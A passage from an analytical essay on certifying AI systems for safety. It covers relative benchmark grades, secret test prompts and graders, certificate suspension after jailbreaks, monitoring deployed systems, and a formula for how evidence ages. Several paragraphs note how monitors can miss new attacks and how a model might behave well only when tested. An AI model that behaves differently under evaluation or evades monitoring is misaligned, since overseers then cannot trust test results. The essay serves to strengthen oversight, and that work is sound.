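AILuminate's grades can change even when the prompts do not, because most of them are relative to a reference model. The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring small models with relatively open weights. A system that gives at most half as many unacceptable answers as the reference is Very Good, and one that gives between one and a half and three times as many is Fair. If 2% of Larch's answers are unacceptable and the reference has 4%, Larch is Very Good. If small models improve and the reference rate falls to 1%, Larch drops to Fair without getting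 any worse. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, because they want expectations to rise as technology improves. But a buyer who wants to follow one product over time needs the percentages as well as the grades.

### Scrutinising a secret test

Outsiders can't check whether secret test questions are sensible. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores benchmarks on how likely they are to mislead users, found that every benchmark with a poor longevity score would last substantially longer if more of it were kept confidential. It notes that this conflicts directly with another assessment of benchmarks, which gives credit for publishing the test data. There were too few long-lasting benchmarks to test whether the longevity scores predict anything, so the case for secrecy still rests mostly on reasoning.

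AILuminate's compromise is quite good. MLCommons drew the official and practice prompts at random from the same pool. It publishes a tenth of the practice set and supplies the rest on request, so anyone who finds silly or badly worded practice prompts can expect a similar share in the official set. A tester could also publish each official set after retiring it, leaving out any jailbreaks that still work.

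The grading is harder to make public. A developer that obtained AILuminate's grading models could build them into its product as a filter and block every answer they would mark down. The product would get a perfect score, but harmful answers that the graders miss would still reach users. MLCommons therefore keeps the graders confidential too. In an FAQ about version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons concedes that its grader's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". At a minimum, a tester with a secret grader should publish the grader's error rate and let an outside reviewer check it.

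### Suspending a certificate

A tester could also let a standing attack team, or anyone seeking a bounty, try to break the certified system at any time. A confirmed success would suspend the certificate until the developer fixed the problem and passed a new test. No AI certificate seems to work this way yet. OpenAI pays bounties for jailbreaks, but it doesn't lose a certificate when someone succeeds. VB100 came closest in version 1.3, which ended certification after two failed tests in a row, but those tests were scheduled.

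This would be the quickest way to respond to a new attack, but it would make suspensions routine. If a new jailbreak appears every six months on average and each suspension lasts a month, the certificate would be suspended about 15% of the time, even if the developer did everything right. A hospital can't switch off a system for that long twice a year, so it would probably learn to ignore the suspensions.

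The rules therefore need a threshold, like FAR.AI's 75% mark for universal jailbreaks, so that no certificate is suspended over a single odd answer. A certificate could also have stages between valid and suspended. AIUC suggests that assurance records distinguish systems that are approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. The current status has to appear somewhere that the tester controls, because a company can leave an old logo on its website. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), a certified company's page in a public registry, already describes AIUC-1's quarterly attacks and annual reviews, and it could also show when a certificate is suspended.

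A developer that pays for its own bounty has a reason to keep the reward small and the rules narrow, since every successful claim now means losing the certificate as well as the money. It would be better for all certified developers to pay into a fund that the tester runs. A tester that sells certificates also loses business by suspending them, but AIUC sells insurance for certified agents too. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC's founders argue that it would therefore lose money if certified agents failed. That might make it quicker to suspend certificates, although an insurer cares most about the losses it covers, which may not include harm to strangers.

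Constant attacks could also spread the methods they are meant to guard against, because every tester, developer and bounty hunter who receives a new jailbreak might leak it. MLCommons does not publish the exact text of its attacks for this reason. The tester can reduce the risk by telling only the affected developers at first. If it has found 20 versions of a jailbreak, it can also send the developer ten and use the other ten to check the fix. A developer that has blocked only the first ten will fail. Any delay in disclosure should be short, because the withheld attacks work.

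### Watching the system in use

Monitoring comes closest to measuring present safety because it examines the version customers are using. The developer or tester watches the deployed system for successful attacks, unusual actions and falling performance, and too many of these problems trigger a review or a shutdown. Monitoring may also make it harder for a model to behave well only when tested, because the model is judged on its ordinary work.

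AIUC-1 requires logs of what an agent does, and recommends reviewing at least quarterly whether the system still detects current attacks. But monitoring the agent across all its risk categories is optional, according to AIUC's comparison of its standard with the Financial Stability Board's proposals. A company can therefore hold the certificate without the monitoring that would show whether the certificate is still accurate.

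AIUC also recommends that monitors rely on records that can be checked, such as which tools the agent used, with what permissions, and what happened as a result, rather than on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Some proposals would have monitors save that reasoning, but it may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so a monitor that relies on it may give false reassurance.

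Monitoring can interrupt useful work, as it did in Singh's banking experiment. It is expensive because people have to review the alarms and read at least a few private conversations. It also can't cover customers whose records the developer doesn't keep.

The worst failure is for the monitor to start missing attacks without anyone noticing. Suppose Larch's monitor recognises 80% of successful attacks when the developer installs it, and attackers then switch to a method that it recognises only 10% of the time. If successful attacks rise from 50 a month to 200, the number of alarms falls from 40 to 20. The system would appear twice as safe even though successful attacks had quadrupled. So the monitor needs its own tests, in which someone carries out new attacks on the live system under controlled conditions and counts how many the monitor catches.

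### Evidence that ages at different rates

All these designs need a rule for when the evidence has become too weak. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose one. They call a system evaluable if it can produce, maintain and renew enough evidence for the people in charge of it to make confident decisions. For a decision *D*, such as keeping a system in use, and a body of evidence *E*, they write the confidence that the decision is justified as Conf(*D* | *E*), a number from 0 to 1. The organisation should go ahead only if

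Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*)

where τ is a threshold that the organisation sets in advance. It should be high when a mistake could cost lives and lower for a minor feature.

Without new evidence, confidence falls as the old evidence ages. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with a simple curve, in which confidence starts at Conf₀ and falls to Conf₀ · e^(−λ*t*) after time *t*. The decay rate λ varies by system. Recertification is due when confidence reaches the threshold τ, at *t* = ln(Conf₀/τ)/λ.

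Suppose confidence starts at 95% and the threshold is 80%. If confidence decays at a rate of 2% a month, the evidence lasts 8.6 months, and at 10% a month it lasts 1.7 months. Raising the threshold to 90% shortens those times to 2.7 months and about 16 days. Srivastava and Sah think a simple classifier in a stable setting might go years between certifications, while an AI agent in a changing market might need a new one within weeks. They object to setting the interval by calendar convention, which is how nearly every scheme in the table sets it.

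They say the curve is only an illustration, and that real decay is often sudden. The curve does fit well when jailbreaks appear at random and nobody has reported one, because the chance that the certificate is still true then falls in this way. Once someone reports a jailbreak, confidence should drop immediately, whatever the curve predicts. A sensible rule would use the curve to set the expiry date and let a confirmed attack override it.

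The larger problem is that nobody knows the decay rate, λ, for language models. Srivastava and Sah want organisations to estimate it from evidence but don't measure it themselves. Testers could estimate it from their own retests. If 61 of 100 certified systems still passed a test with fresh attacks after three months, the decay rate would be about one-sixth a month, as in the Larch example. AIUC's quarterly tests could produce such figures if the attacks are new each time, and publishing them would help buyers.

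The starting confidence needs checking too. Srivastava and Sah compare two organisations that are both 95% sure their systems are safe. One is right 95% of the time when it is that sure, and the other only 65%. The rule would let both go ahead. An organisation can check its own accuracy on common failures by recording how often its confident judgements prove right. It can't do this for a safeguard against biological weapons, because there should be almost no failures to count.

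GovAI's proposal, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, relies more on public reporting than on a formula. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and what the model can do once someone does. They would also report how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge. A buyer or regulator could then see whether a developer had retested its safeguards after a new jailbreak appeared or had only issued a press statement.

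GovAI also wants developers to specify how safeguards must get stronger as a model becomes more useful to someone planning a biological attack. Developers often sort models into broad capability tiers, and a model at the top of a tier can be much more dangerous than one at the bottom. In Srivastava and Sah's terms, τ should rise with the model's ability. Evidence that was good enough for last year's model may be too weak for this year's, even if the safeguards work as well as before.

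The proposal sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of results into one judgement about whether the safeguards are adequate against a particular type of attacker. GovAI presents this as preliminary. Most current tests cover the safeguards around the model itself but not access controls or monitoring after release, so some of the evidence for such a level doesn't exist yet.

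### The burden on small companies

Frequent testing favours large firms, which already have compliance staff and can spread the cost over more customers. A first AIUC-1 certificate takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Sigman. A company that had to repeat the whole process every quarter could spend eight of every 13 weeks on it. AIUC avoids this by repeating only the technical tests each quarter, but those can still be a lot of work. KPMG (2026) mentioned more than 900 technical tests when it announced in August that one of its own AI platforms had earned the certificate.

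Testers can reduce the burden by testing lower-risk systems less often. A small company whose agent books restaurant tables needs fewer tests than a large one whose model can write working cyberattacks. Small companies can also share the cost, since many of them build on the same few models. One thorough test of the underlying model could serve all of them, and each company would test only what it had added, such as its own instructions and tools.

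AIUC supports pooled assurance of this kind but warns that relying on a few testers or methods can create "correlated false confidence". If 500 products share one test of the underlying model and that test misses a jailbreak, all 500 certificates could be wrong at once.
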